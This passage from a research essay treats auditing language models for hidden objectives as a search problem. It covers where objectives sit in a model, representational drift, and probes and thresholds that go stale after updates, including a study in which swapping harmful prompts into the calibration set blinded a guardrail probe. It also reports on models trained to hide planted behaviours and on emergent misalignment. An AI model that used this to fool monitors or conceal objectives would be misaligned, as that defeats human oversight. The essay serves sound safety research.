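Compared with the horizon-optimal plan, the worst-case plan loses 0.117 if the planner's original law is right and gains 0.193 if the opposite law is right. A planner who is more than 62% sure of the original law should therefore prefer the horizon-optimal plan. A plan optimized for the probabilities the planner actually assigns to the two laws would be at least as good as either.

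The worst-case plan protects only against the laws on the list. If the target moves to cell C, which the planner never considered, all three plans waste the second unit of effort. Adding laws could prevent this, but it could also lower the guarantee. A far-fetched law would also influence the plan as much as a likely one.

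## What it would mean for an objective to have a location that moves

A hidden objective may not have a definite position as a raft does, so an auditor has to decide what counts as its location before writing down a law for how it moves.

The search formulas assume that the target is in exactly one cell in each period, that the searcher can find it only by searching that cell, and that the searcher would recognise it. Squares of ocean satisfy the first two assumptions automatically, but parts of a model may not.

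### Candidates for a location

The simplest candidate for a location is a layer. An auditor can search one layer at a time by saving its activations and training probes on them. But in most language models each layer adds its output to a running total that is passed to later layers, so a probe that works at layer 20 would often work at layer 21 if the auditor retrained it there. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), which follows features through the training of image models, gives each feature a centre of mass across layers and reports how many features are widely spread. The centre can be misleading for widely spread features, because a feature that is equally strong in layers 2 and 10 has its centre at layer 6, where it may be absent.

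A direction in activation space is more precise, but directions don't divide the space into separate cells. A probe for one direction also responds to features at an angle to it, and at 60 degrees the response is half as strong as it would be for a feature aligned with the probe.

A concept may also need more than one direction. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, treat a concept as a region. They collect activations for 50 examples of the concept and take the average direction as the region's axis. The region is the narrowest cone around that axis that contains all 50 examples, cut off at the lengths of the shortest and longest activations. On average, it contained 94% of new examples of the concept.

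However, the region also contained many activations that didn't belong to the concept. In the language layers of Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, only 50.7% of the activations inside a visual concept's region belonged to that concept, about the same as the share of test images that showed it (half). In a text model, 78.6% of the activations inside the region for a group of words belonged to that group. In one image model, the examples of "stripes" formed two separate clusters, which a single axis can't describe.

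A learned dictionary gives the auditor a finite list of places to look. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activation ≈ sum over features i of (strength of feature i) × (direction of feature i)

Each entry in the list is a feature, which an auditor can study by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The list is the closest thing to a grid of cells, but the searcher made it. A second dictionary trained on the same activations will number its features differently and may divide concepts differently. The objective could be spread across several entries or missing from the dictionary altogether.

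A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. It matches what an objective does better than the other internal candidates, because an objective affects behaviour only through what the model computes. But circuits are hard to list and to recognise. One experiment in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examines a tiny network that checks whether brackets match. Two of its eight attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) had almost no effect on the output, although their weights were about as large as those of heads that mattered. An auditor therefore has to disable components and measure the effect. Even eight heads form 255 possible groups, and a large model has thousands of heads.

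Finally, an auditor could define an objective's location as the set of situations in which it affects what the model does. The cells are then kinds of prompt, and the auditor can search them without access to the model's internals. The objective may affect behaviour in many cells at once, and finding it in one does not reveal which part of the model produces it.

Finding a concept inside a model is also different from finding an objective. A model needs some representation of flattery to define the word, whether or not it flatters anyone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network alone. To connect a feature with an objective, the auditor has to change the feature and check whether the behaviour changes too.

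### Objectives in several places, or in none

An objective that exists in several places at once can be easier to find. Suppose a model has 20 layers and a probe could detect the objective in any of five adjacent layers. The auditor only needs to check layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, because any five adjacent layers include one of these.

The search formula can handle such copies. If looks are independent, the probability of missing the target is exp(−total), where the total includes sensitivity times effort for every cell that holds a copy. This probability is still convex in the plan, so the planner can find an optimum by equalizing marginal gains. But each period no longer reduces to Brown's search for a target in a single cell, because looks in two cells could find the same objective.

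The search is harder if the objective consists of parts that the auditor would recognise only together. Suppose two parts are in different cells, each with a sensitivity of 1, and the auditor divides the effort evenly between them. One unit of effort finds both parts with probability (1 − exp(−0.5))² = 0.155, and two units with probability (1 − exp(−1))² = 0.400. The second unit raises the probability more than the first, so the search no longer has diminishing returns.

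This can reverse the usual advice to divide search effort between equally likely locations. If the parts are equally likely to be in either of two pairs of cells, dividing two units of effort evenly between the pairs succeeds with probability 0.155, while spending both on one pair succeeds with probability 0.200. Brown's guarantee fails here because averaging two good plans can produce a worse one.

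There may also be no single objective. A model might have two unrelated habits, such as flattering users because of one set of training examples and hiding its mistakes because of another. An auditor could represent this as an extra cell where the sensitivity is zero. If that cell starts with probability 0.5 and a search would find a localized objective 80% of the time, a failed search raises the extra cell's probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model was harmless or had harmful habits with no common source.

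### What auditors have found in a single checkpoint

Researchers can test audits by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that tested whether auditors could identify a model's hidden objective using behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

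In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adopted this technique and tested it on many more models. They planted one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in each of several copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to admit to the behaviour, again using one of two methods. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of methods gave 56 models.

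Their auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the target and use one extra set of tools, then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tools.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. A similar tool that made the target write user messages reached 53.2%. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for these techniques, they helped no more than ordinary chat.

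Tools that used the target's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker method of discouraging confession, but made little difference for models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. One tool that pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

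These results provide little evidence about whether the behaviours had an internal location, because the auditor never searched for one. The sparse autoencoder read activations only at layer 50, on 50 general prompts, and the steering tools acted only at layer 40. If a behaviour affected other layers, or only certain prompts, these tools could miss it however long the auditor used them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor sometimes failed even when good evidence was available, because it neglected a tool, could not separate the relevant output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess.

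There is better evidence for regions of behaviour. Across the four models that shared each behaviour, auditors using only chat identified unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When the auditor could also read conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool, the counts were 37 for animal welfare and 41 for deference. In search theory terms, sensitivity depended on both the cell (the behaviour) and the sensor (the auditor's tools). Overall averages don't show this difference, and repeating an audit may not help if the tool rarely reaches the right kind of prompt.

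Wu and Che used a different method to find a planted objective inside the model. They trained a shared dictionary on four language models, then used its features to approximate the activations of a fifth. They used a second dictionary to describe only what the first could not, so it should contain whatever the fifth model did not share with the other four.

The researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in versions of Mistral and Qwen. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary in all six test runs, three for each model. Changing the model's activations along the directions the method had found reduced the planted behaviour to zero for every objective, without affecting matched controls. On Mistral, they also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a dictionary shared between two models, but neither ranked the planted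 objective first.

This shows that a direction can control an objective, at least at the depth tested, 60% of the way through the model. It doesn't show that the objective existed only there, since blocking one step of a process can stop the whole process. The first dictionary also left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's, so the second had a great deal left to describe.

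In both projects, the researchers planted each objective by briefly training a small set of added weights towards it. An objective that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. Promoting an invented dessert is also easier to recognise than an objective such as pleasing a grader, which could look like ordinary helpfulness.

### Three kinds of change between checkpoints

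An auditor might find a direction that controls the objective at one checkpoint but not at the next. The objective may not have changed, because training can rotate the coordinates in which the model represents everything, including the objective.

Let x be an activation and W the weights that the next layer multiplies it by. If training turns every activation by a rotation R and adjusts the weights to match, the new activation is Rx and the new weights are WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The next layer then receives

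WRᵀ × Rx = Wx

exactly as before. The model's output and everything it represents are the same, but a feature that lay along direction v now lies along Rv. If R is a quarter turn in the plane containing v, the old probe reads zero for that feature.

This is closer to a rotation of the coordinate system than to movement of the objective within it. If the auditor can estimate R, they can correct for the rotation without searching again.

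The other two changes do alter what the model represents. A feature can strengthen, becoming active more often or more strongly, or it can weaken. It can also appear or disappear. In the search problem, strengthening changes the sensitivity in a cell, and appearing puts a target in an empty sea. Only a shift between layers, or from one set of features to another, resembles a raft crossing from one cell to another. A motion law for objectives would therefore need an "absent" state as well as probabilities of moving between places.

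The last two changes can also be hard to tell apart. A feature that strengthens from almost nothing seems to appear when the auditor's tools can first detect it, so the apparent date can depend on the tools used.

Neuroscientists meet a similar problem when brain cells change their responses to the same stimulus over time. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reserves the word "drift" for changes that don't affect performance, and calls the rest learning or forgetting. The distinction is useful, but an auditor can measure performance only on particular tests. A model whose score on one test stays constant might be learning something that the test doesn't cover.

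An auditor can check for rotation by measuring how far each input's activation moves between two checkpoints, and how similar the activations of different inputs are within each checkpoint. A rotation moves the activations but leaves their similarities unchanged, because it preserves lengths and angles. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) makes both measurements for a network that learns a series of tasks, using the same inputs from the first task at each of 20 checkpoints.

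A rotation is harmless only if the later layers adjust to it. The experiments in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) keep the final layer fixed while training changes other parts of the model. A rotation just before that layer would change the output, but some standard similarity measures would not detect it.

### Following features through training

A crosscoder is a dictionary of features that several checkpoints share. For each input, it computes one list of feature strengths for all the checkpoints, but each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint. If the coordinates rotate between checkpoints, a feature's direction can change while the feature keeps its position in the list.

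The lengths of these directions show which checkpoints have the feature. For two checkpoints, researchers divide the length at the second by the sum of the two lengths. A result near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, 0.5 means both have it equally, and a result near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second. A rotation doesn't affect this ratio, because it changes directions but not lengths.

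Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three language models of about a billion parameters learned grammar. They estimated how much disabling each feature would affect the model's choice of the right verb form, then compared the effect at three checkpoints. In one model, Pythia-1B, a feature for prepositions had 99% of its total effect at the last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A feature for the letters "man", usually as the noun, had 52% of its effect after 1 billion tokens, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion.

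The model might have kept the second feature throughout, even though it seems to vanish and return. The measure covers only the feature's importance for one grammatical task, which could have fallen for a time while the model used other features for that task. Crosscoders can also make a feature seem to disappear when it hasn't. Wu and Che cite evidence that the usual penalty for using too many features can make shared features look specific to one model, and Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this kind.

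Xu and colleagues' SAE-Track method, described in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), trains a series of sparse autoencoders along the training run. Each one starts from the previous checkpoint's dictionary and adapts it to the next checkpoint. If the coordinates turn slowly, a feature's dictionary entry can follow the feature. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues object that an inherited dictionary is poorly suited to detecting new features, because it begins with entries for the old ones.

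Their own method trains a single dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints, then holds it fixed. Each feature is the same direction at every checkpoint, so the researchers can measure how its average strength changes between checkpoints. They applied this to 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the model's output.

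The strengthened features mostly concerned layout, such as line breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers added these features' directions to the original model's activations, the share of its answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The directions were therefore sufficient to produce at least this effect.

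A fixed dictionary can't distinguish a rotation from a change in what the model represents. Suppose a feature of strength 1 turns by 44 degrees. Its strength along the old direction falls to 0.72, and it gains a component of strength 0.69 at right angles to that direction. The dictionary would show one feature weakening and possibly another appearing, although the model still represents the same thing. The method is therefore safer when training barely rotates the coordinates.

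The most direct method is to estimate the rotation. Researchers run the same texts through both checkpoints and solve exactly for the rotation that brings the two sets of activations closest together. They can then keep using the old dictionary on the rotated activations. This corrects only for rotation, so any remaining error may reflect a change in what the model represents.

McCann tested this on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using checkpoints from training steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary trained at one checkpoint explained 0.907 of the variance in the activations there. At the other checkpoint its explained variance was −0.86, so its squared error was 1.86 times that of always predicting the average activation. Rotating the activations raised the explained variance to 0.73.

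Rotation therefore accounts for much of the apparent change. The remaining error is about three times the error at the original checkpoint, so some features may also have strengthened, weakened or appeared. The result comes from one training run and one layer of a very small model.

### How far representations move

These studies measure change differently, but most of their results can be converted to cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. Tang and colleagues report cosine distance directly. The values below for McCann's rotation and Wu's experiments are calculated from the published figures, and those for Wu assume that the activations turned without changing length.

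| Training | What moved | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, pretraining, steps 3,000 to 143,000 | Average direction at layer 3 | 0.28 |
| CLIP image model, pretraining after epoch 10 | Concept axes in the final block | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Qwen2-VL, 200 steps of reinforcement learning | Concept axes at layer 27 | 0.018 to 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 750 steps of reinforcement learning | Average over 18 mathematical concepts | Below 0.00001 |
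| 48-layer language model, seven tasks, one set of added weights | Activations for mathematics and code | 0.47 and 0.08 |
| The same model and tasks, changing only a memory table | Activations for mathematics and code | 0.03 and 0.01 |

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of data, moved representations much further than reinforcement learning did. The contrast is clearest in the work of Tang and colleagues, who used the same measure for both. During CLIP's pretraining, concept axes turned in every part of the network they examined. During Qwen2-VL's reinforcement learning, almost all the movement was at layer 27, the last layer, where the axes turned by only 11 to 15 degrees.

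But later training can also cause large changes. In Wu's experiments, where a model learned seven tasks in turn, the added weights changed its activations for general mathematics by 97% of their original size. That is more than the change of about 74% that the rotation in Pythia-70m would produce for an average direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that a map from the end of pretraining is still accurate after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

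The smallest values in the table partly reflect how the researchers measured change. A concept's axis is the average direction of its activations, so anything common to all activations affects every axis. If this common part is large, the part specific to the concept could change a lot without turning the axis much. This is a real possibility in Qwen2-VL because its visual regions overlapped heavily.

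The measured axis also depends on the choice of examples. Two axes for the same concept in the same model, fitted to different sets of 50 examples, were 0.014 apart on average across the models that Tang and colleagues tested. That is close to the lower end of the range of movement in Qwen2-VL. An auditor who used new examples at each checkpoint could mistake this sampling error for movement.

A concept's region can also change while its axis stays still. In the second reinforcement learning run, the region for "minute" as a unit of time narrowed at the last layer, where the cosine distance from the axis to its farthest example fell from 0.711 to 0.594. Only 7 of the 18 concepts changed in width by more than 0.005 at that layer. An average over all the axes would miss such changes.

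The size of an estimated rotation can overstate how much the activations have changed. McCann also compared two late checkpoints of the bracket-checking network. At the input, the estimated rotation was almost as large as a random one, yet the old dictionary still explained at least 90% of the variance without any correction. McCann concludes that drift was concentrated at the input, but more likely the activations there used only a few of the 64 available dimensions. Rotating the unused dimensions doesn't affect the fit, so the estimated rotation can be large even if the dimensions in use have barely moved.

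Explained variance has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when individual features don't match. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. After rotation, a dictionary from one copy explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the others. But when McCann compared how strongly each feature responded to the same texts in two copies, the average correlation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. An auditor who checked only explained variance could think the map still worked when it had lost the one feature that mattered.

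A third measure gives a different result from the other two. When McCann trained a separate dictionary for each copy and compared the feature directions without any rotation, at least 99% of the features at intermediate layers had a close match. McCann takes this to mean that the directions are aligned, while the part of the dictionary that reads activations uses rotated coordinates. But a random rotation of the whole space would rotate the feature directions too, so they should not match. They may have matched because the dictionaries began training from the same random numbers and stayed close to them. If so, the match would come from how McCann trained the dictionaries rather than from what the models had in common.

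The total distance a representation has moved also doesn't show how it got there. If each training stage moved it in an unrelated direction, the squared distance from the start would equal the sum of the squared distances for each stage. In Wu's experiments, the squared distance from the start was 40% to 56% of that sum for the two methods that used added weights, and 15% for the memory table. Later changes therefore partly undid earlier ones, and a motion law that treated the stages as independent steps would overestimate the distance from the start.

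Movement can also stop while behaviour is still changing. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in runs where training updated all the weights, the size of the drift levelled off by the tenth step and no longer indicated how far a model had moved towards misaligned behaviour.

The choice of texts may matter more than any of this. Wu compared how much the model forgot about each task with how far its activations had moved since it learned that task. Movement on the task's own inputs predicted forgetting with a rank correlation of 0.85, while movement on general mathematics and code did not determine it. To track an objective, an auditor would likewise need inputs that activate it. If nobody has found the objective yet, the auditor would have to guess those inputs.

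## Detectors that lose accuracy as the model changes

The training that moves the target in an AI model can also make the detector less accurate. In a search at sea, a raft's drift doesn't affect how well the crew can see. Rough weather can make the raft harder to spot, but a planner who knows the weather can adjust the assumed sensitivity before the aircraft takes off. A probe is trained on one checkpoint's activations. If later training changes how the model encodes the same concept, the probe still applies its old rule and may become a stale probe, one that has lost accuracy because the model changed.

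In search terms, the sensitivity w depends on the checkpoint as well as the cell. Brown's condition allows for this because each period can have its own sensitivities, but the auditor may not know that the sensitivity has changed.

### The value of a failed search

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden objective is in a certain part of the model. When the auditor trained the probe, each look had a 0.738 chance of finding an objective there. At a later checkpoint the chance is only 0.365, but the auditor still uses the old figure. (Both numbers come from a real probe for harmful prompts, before and after an update discussed below.) After three independent looks find nothing, the auditor calculates the probability that the objective is there as

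0.262³ / (0.262³ + 1) = 0.018

With the true sensitivity, it is

0.635³ / (0.635³ + 1) = 0.204

The auditor therefore thinks the chance is 2% when it should be 20%, and will probably search elsewhere.

Running the probe on more inputs may not help, because the misses can all have the same cause, just as repeated searches can all miss the raft because it is the colour of the water. Suppose the objective is initially 50% likely to be present, and there is a 30% chance that the probe can no longer detect it at all. Then no number of failed looks can bring the probability that it is present below 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or 23%.

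### How often probes go stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and applied the same probes to the updated versions. Three of the four kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, respectively. The fourth, the refusal probe, was trained to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

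Some of the twelve updates were quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The others were LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers across these updates gave 2,520 test cases.

Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

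| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The evidence is weaker than the number of test cases suggests. Merging the added weights barely changes the calculation, so the second and third rows are nearly the same experiment. The main comparison includes only four distinct fine-tuning runs for each of two models. Still, the gap between fine-tuning and quantization is large, and it appears in both models.

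Losses also varied by type of probe. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for privacy probes, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cases were quantization, and only 16 of those 840 cases had such a fall. For fine-tuning alone, the share must be at least 82% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal.

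The refusal probes stayed accurate even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe has lost accuracy because training changed the related behaviour, or that it still works because training targeted something else. Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they depend on a fine detail of the text, which the model may encode in directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. The study didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a probe for a narrow objective could be fragile too.

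Some of the loss of accuracy is predictable. Duan trained a second set of models to rank probes by their likely loss of AUC, using only information available before the update. For a type of update missing from these models' training data, their rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a new language model, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64). An auditor could use such a ranking to decide which probes to check first.

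### Repairing a probe without labels

An auditor may be able to repair a stale probe by realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old coordinates, as McCann's rotation did for an old dictionary. Realignment uses both checkpoints' activations on the same texts. These texts need no labels, but the auditor needs either the old checkpoint or its stored activations for them.

Duan tried this on a separate set of 216 cases. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A case counted as repaired if realignment recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but typical results were much better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the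 probes worse, so the correct pairing mattered.

Realignment might work less well for a hidden objective. If the objective is active only on rare inputs, ordinary texts contain little information about how its direction has changed, so the map could fit those texts well and still get the objective's direction wrong.

Another approach describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) trained refusal probes on these angles and then fine-tuned the models. The probes lost 0 to 4 points of AUC (out of 100), while ordinary probes lost 5 to 10.

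Much of the anchored probes' benefit may come from combining layers. The successful version combined six layers, while the ordinary probes each read one, and anchored probes that read a single layer were sometimes worse than ordinary ones. The benefit doesn't seem to come from rotations preserving angles. That property helps only if the auditor recomputes the anchors with the updated model, and the probes did about as well or better with the old anchors.

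Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between different models. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS, close to guessing. A new probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.79, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe failed to detect. An auditor without labelled examples would have had no direct way to discover that failure.

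### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can study staleness by comparing a frozen probe, trained once, with one they refit at every checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) did this in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* for a language model during reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts listed several pairs of names and tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for the task paired with one of the names. They trained the probes to identify the right task from the model's activations.

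Both probes began with an accuracy of 0.864. By the end, the frozen probe had fallen to 0.714 and the refitted one to 0.792. The refitted probe's loss of 0.072 was not necessarily caused by information disappearing from the model, nor the frozen probe's additional loss of 0.078 by rotation.

The comparison doesn't support that division, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out. A refitted probe can find only what its method can learn from its training examples, so its accuracy could fall even if the model has lost no information. The model might still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't separate, or in a layer that the probe doesn't read.

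The difference between the two probes doesn't measure rotation either, because a frozen probe also loses accuracy if activations shift or stretch, or if the model drops one of several features that carried the information. In the last case, a refitted probe could recover by using another feature, although nothing had rotated. Similarly, Duan's finding that retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC shows that the models still held usable information, but not that it was in the same feature as before.

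A more informative test would estimate the rotation from unlabelled texts, correct for it, and then apply the frozen probe. Any accuracy the probe regained would be the part of the loss that rotation could explain. Even the refitted probe's decline is uncertain, because in a separate measurement Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in a refitted probe over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code.

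### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples. To raise an alarm, the auditor also needs a threshold, and a model update can make the old threshold unreliable without changing the ranking.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the auditor sets the threshold 2.33 above their average, so that 1% of them cause false alarms. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the ranking stays the same, but 15% of harmless prompts now cause false alarms.

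In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a change of this size in a real model. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.0058. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, but if one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the chance that an alarm is correct falls from 28% to 5%.

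The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests on 16 public model updates, and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. Most of the increases came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model. The tests of those updates also used a different prompt format from the rest, so the type of update may not be the reason.

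The single fall, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, matters most for a failed search. The detection rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, the figures used in the example at the start of this section, while AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An auditor who checked only AUC would have thought the probe was nearly as good as before, although it now missed most harmful prompts.

The auditor can correct the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new checkpoint and choosing a new threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the rate to within 2% of its target. Realignment preserved AUC but corrected the false-alarm rate less reliably. The rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one type of map, and in 13 of 27 with a pure rotation.

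Resetting the threshold works only if the stored prompts are harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim secretly replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the probe detected at most 1.7% of harmful prompts at the new threshold. An auditor could cause the same failure by accident if a hidden objective was already active in a few of the texts they had labelled harmless.

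### A probe that lasted through pretraining

Some probes lose little accuracy as the model trains. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network to read activations from every layer of OLMo-3-7B and predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. A probe from training step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.76 at that checkpoint and 0.75 at the end of pretraining, more than a million steps later. A similar probe for Apertus-8B went from 0.78 to 0.74. A second probe design, which added weights to the model being tested, had a larger drop in AUC, from 0.67 to 0.57.

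Liu and colleagues take the first design's stability as evidence that the relationship between activations and correct answers hardly changes during training. The design could also be stable because hard questions tend to stay hard. A probe that mainly recognised difficult questions would keep ranking questions well, even if it picked up little about the model's state.

One of their own tests fits this explanation. When they damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe predicted a fall from 52% to only 46%. Its AUC stayed above 0.75, so its ranking again held up even though it missed most of the change in the model. A hidden objective is also a property of the model, so an auditor should be wary of a probe whose accuracy may come from the prompts.

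### Measuring sensitivity again

An auditor should therefore measure the probe's sensitivity at every checkpoint before counting a failed search as evidence. The auditor uses harmless examples to set the threshold, then measures how often the probe detects the target at that threshold in examples known to contain it. If the probe detects the target in a share r of these examples in one look, the sensitivity per look is −ln(1 − r).

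Small sets of known positives give only rough estimates of the detection rate. If a probe detects 18 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. But a rough estimate can still reveal a serious failure. Shire and Kim altered some updates so that the probe would miss one category of harmful prompts. In three of the runs, neither AUC nor an estimate of the false-alarm rate revealed the problem. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 known positives per category revealed it in all three, although Shire and Kim designed this test only after seeing the results of the attack.

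Developers should also keep such a detector out of training, because a detector used as a training signal can lose its value as evidence.

An auditor has no known positives for a hidden objective that nobody has found. The auditor could plant a similar objective in a copy of each checkpoint and measure how often the probe detects it. This might overestimate sensitivity, since planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. It could also underestimate sensitivity, because planting an objective usually means fine-tuning the copy, which can make the probe less accurate. The auditor can check for this loss of accuracy by testing a probe for a familiar concept on the copy before and after planting.

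Testing probes for familiar concepts is a poor way to check whether a probe for the objective still works. In Duan's experiments, when the refusal probes still worked after fine-tuning, the privacy probes usually did not.

If an auditor can't measure a detector's sensitivity well, they can consider several possible values at once, as a rescue planner does with an uncertain leeway coefficient. Suppose the objective again has a 50% chance of being in the part of the model being searched. If it is there, each look would find it with probability 0.7, 0.35 or 0, and the auditor thinks these values are equally likely. After three failed looks, there is still a 30% chance that the objective is there, and if it is, there is a 77% chance that the probe can't detect it at all. The auditor would then do better to switch to another kind of detector than to try the same probe on more inputs.

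## Objectives that appear during training, and whether their course can be predicted

A raft is in the sea throughout the search, but a hidden objective may appear only partway through training, or never. The motion law must therefore include the probability of onset, meaning the objective's first appearance.

### Adding an absent state

The simplest way to include onset is to add one more cell, called absent, where the sensitivity is always zero. No published audit seems to use this model, so the examples below are only illustrations. Let h_t be the onset probability, which is the chance that an objective absent at checkpoint t appears before checkpoint t + 1. Let a_j be the chance that a new objective appears in cell j. Then

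probability of moving from absent to cell j = h_t × a_j

probability of staying absent = 1 − h_t

Training might also remove an objective, so each ordinary cell can have a small probability of moving back to absent. The result is still a Markov chain, so the forward-backward algorithm works on it unchanged. SAROPS similarly draws a random time for the accident, but it assumes that one happened.

Suppose the onset probability is 5% in every interval and an objective never disappears once it appears. After ten intervals, the objective is still absent with probability 0.95^10 = 0.60. Even a perfect search of every checkpoint would find it only 40% of the time, so the auditor should compare a plan's probability of detection with 0.40 rather than 1.

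Because an objective can appear during training, a series of failed searches can also reassure an auditor only to a limited extent. If a stationary target is present with probability 0.5, and each search would find it half the time, ten failed searches reduce that probability to 0.1%. But an auditor who searches each new checkpoint has to allow for an objective that appeared since the last one. If an objective appears between checkpoints with probability h, and each search would find an existing one with a larger probability d, then over repeated failed searches the probability that one exists settles at h/d just before each search. With h = 0.05 and d = 0.5, this is 10%. A failed search lowers it to 5.3%, and the next interval of training raises it to 10% again, so a hundred failed searches give the auditor hardly any more reason for confidence than ten.

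Not finding the objective at an early checkpoint is even weaker evidence. If a perfect search shows that the objective is absent at one checkpoint, there is a 23% chance that it will have appeared five intervals later.

### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Researchers can observe the onset of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* credits Betley and colleagues with reporting the effect in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues then produced it in smaller models, and Soligo and colleagues found that removing a direction in activation space suppressed it. The misaligned models don't hide their behaviour, so they are only a partial stand-in for models with hidden objectives.

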